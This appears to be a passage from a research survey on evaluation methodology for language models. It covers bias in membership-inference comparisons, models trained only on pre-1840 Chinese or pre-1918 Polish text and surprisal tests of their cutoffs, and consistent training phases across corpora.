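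Filtering without such matching can bias the comparison, because the unseen texts that remain are unusual. The table shows how well a classifier could separate seen from unseen text using the words alone. A fair comparison needs an AUROC near 0.5, though even then a better classifier might find a difference.

| Seen and unseen text | AUROC from words alone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, before 2017 and from 2023 | 0.99 | Meeus and colleagues |
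| Middle parts of books from 1850–1910, by upload date | 0.89 | Meeus and colleagues |
| Biomedical articles in the Pile, random split | 0.48 | Meeus and colleagues |
| The same articles after strict filtering for overlap | 0.78 | Meeus and colleagues |
| The Pile, before and after a point in training | 0.51 | Wang and colleagues |
| Matched and filtered texts for OLMo 2 | 0.50 | Shi and colleagues |

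*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) suggests reweighting the data when matching isn't possible, using an estimate of how likely each item was to be in the training set given its content. In a test on images, this lowered an inflated AUROC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 for matched data. The method needs similar items in both groups, so it is little help with Wikipedia articles about 2023, which are all in one group.

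### Training a model only on old text

A researcher can also choose the cutoff date first and train a model only on earlier text, as with TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913. Two projects from 2026 show that such a cutoff is hard to enforce and to test.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 Chinese books meant to predate 1840. The source collections give no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had little text from after 1644, but some from the twentieth century. For the second attempt, a language model dated most of the books from their titles and opening lines, and a program deleted paragraphs with late names and dates. Liu then searched for other signs of late text and still found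 at least four books that were probably too recent, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic.

To test the cutoff, Liu used a history compiled between 1914 and 1927 that narrates events year by year. Let $h_M$ be the average surprisal per character for the model under test and $h_R$ that for a modern reference model. The rise is

$$\frac{h_M(\text{after 1840})/h_R(\text{after 1840})}{h_M(\text{up to 1820})/h_R(\text{up to 1820})}$$

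For Lüshi-1840 this is 1.326/0.958, or about 1.38.

| Model | Rise |
|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.38 |
| Four modern general-purpose models | 0.99–1.01 |
| Modern model trained further on a collection completed in 1782 | 1.20 |
| GPT-2 trained on old texts that include the test history | 1.09 |
| Small model, text up to 1840 | 1.33 |
| Small model, the same text plus later court records and books | 1.16 |
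| Small model, text up to 1644 | 1.09 |

Other models of older text therefore show a rise too, even one that had the test history in its training data. Liu warns that the shape of the curve can't be used to date a model. The comparison between the small models is better evidence. Adding later material roughly halved the excess over 1, though it increased the training text by only 2.7%. The models with and without this material had nearly the same surprisal for every decade through the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added court records begin.

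Even this shows only which sources the model was trained on. Most of the court chronicles in the 1840 corpus end in 1820, so its effective cutoff is closer to 1820 than to 1840. None of Liu's tests on the model would detect the late material that remains in the corpus.

Kocur's Polish models have up to 349 million parameters and were trained on text from no later than 1918. Kocur placed 14 terms from the period and 14 later ones in sentences written in an old style, and measured surprisal in bits per byte, which makes it possible to compare models with different tokenisers.

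| Model | Period terms | Later terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million parameters | 0.89 | 3.95 | 3.06 |
| Bielik, modern, 1.6 billion | 1.39 | 1.26 | −0.13 |
| papuGaPT2, modern, 124 million | 1.50 | 1.22 | −0.28 |

The old-text model does better than the modern ones on period terms and much worse on later terms, a pattern that a general difference in quality would not produce. Kocur had used some of the later terms to exclude documents from the corpus, so a high score on them was partly a result of that filtering. With 14 new terms, including the Polish for "penicillin" and "helicopter", the difference was 3.11.

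The surprisal test measures vocabulary more than knowledge. The Polish for "Second World War" had a surprisal of only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. A model whose training text ended in 1890 would presumably also assign high surprisal to "penicillin", so the test can't confirm that this model's text ends in 1918. Kocur's audit also found that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, measured in bytes, was later text.

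### What date-limited models could add

Suppose a probe for verb tense in a modern model scores 10 points lower on letters from 1850 than on letters from 2020. A researcher could fit the same kind of probe on a model trained only on text from a limited period. If the score on the old letters is again 10 points lower, the old letters are probably harder or less informative. If the difference reverses, it more likely depends on each model's training text.

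There is some reason to expect models trained on different text to differ internally. When Kocur put four passages in old spelling before a prompt, the largest Wieszcz-XIX model used the modern form in 3% of the words where the spellings differ, compared with 45% for Bielik. But Liu and Kocur measured predictions, and a probe might find the internal representations more alike than the output.

Heads with the same number need not correspond across models, so the comparison would have to use scores, ideally with a floor and a ceiling for each corpus. It would also need models of similar size, trained on similar amounts of text. Liu's small models come close, since they share an architecture, a tokeniser and a training schedule. Date-limited models would also help control for exposure, because text from after the cutoff is certain to be new to them, apart from known contamination. However, its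 topics and vocabulary would also be new.

### Similar behaviour from different training corpora

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares models trained on OpenWebText with models trained on the Pile, using 1,418 checkpoints in all. It measures the probabilities the models gave to words in FineWeb sentences absent from both training corpora.

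Three simple measures accounted for up to 98% of the variation in these log-probabilities: how common the word is, how likely it is after the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to the context. In every model, the influence of word frequency rose first, then fell as the influence of five-word sequences grew, and finally both levelled off. The timing of these stages varied between models. Counting words and sequences in the other training corpus instead of the model's own made little difference.

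Both corpora consist largely of modern English, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on nineteenth-century text would go through the same phases. It also provides no direct evidence about internals. Some of the models were not transformers and lacked the usual kind of attention heads, yet they went through the same phases, so models can behave similarly without having the same components.

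Previous-token heads would be a good test case. In Trott's Pile-trained Pythia models, they emerged after roughly 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture on OpenWebText for 4,000 steps, also about two billion tokens. If the heads' emergence depends on the number of steps, they should appear well before the end of that training. If it depends on the number of tokens, they should appear only around the end. To test for an effect of period, researchers could look for the same heads in a set of small models that Liu mentions, which were pretrained on five different periods of English.
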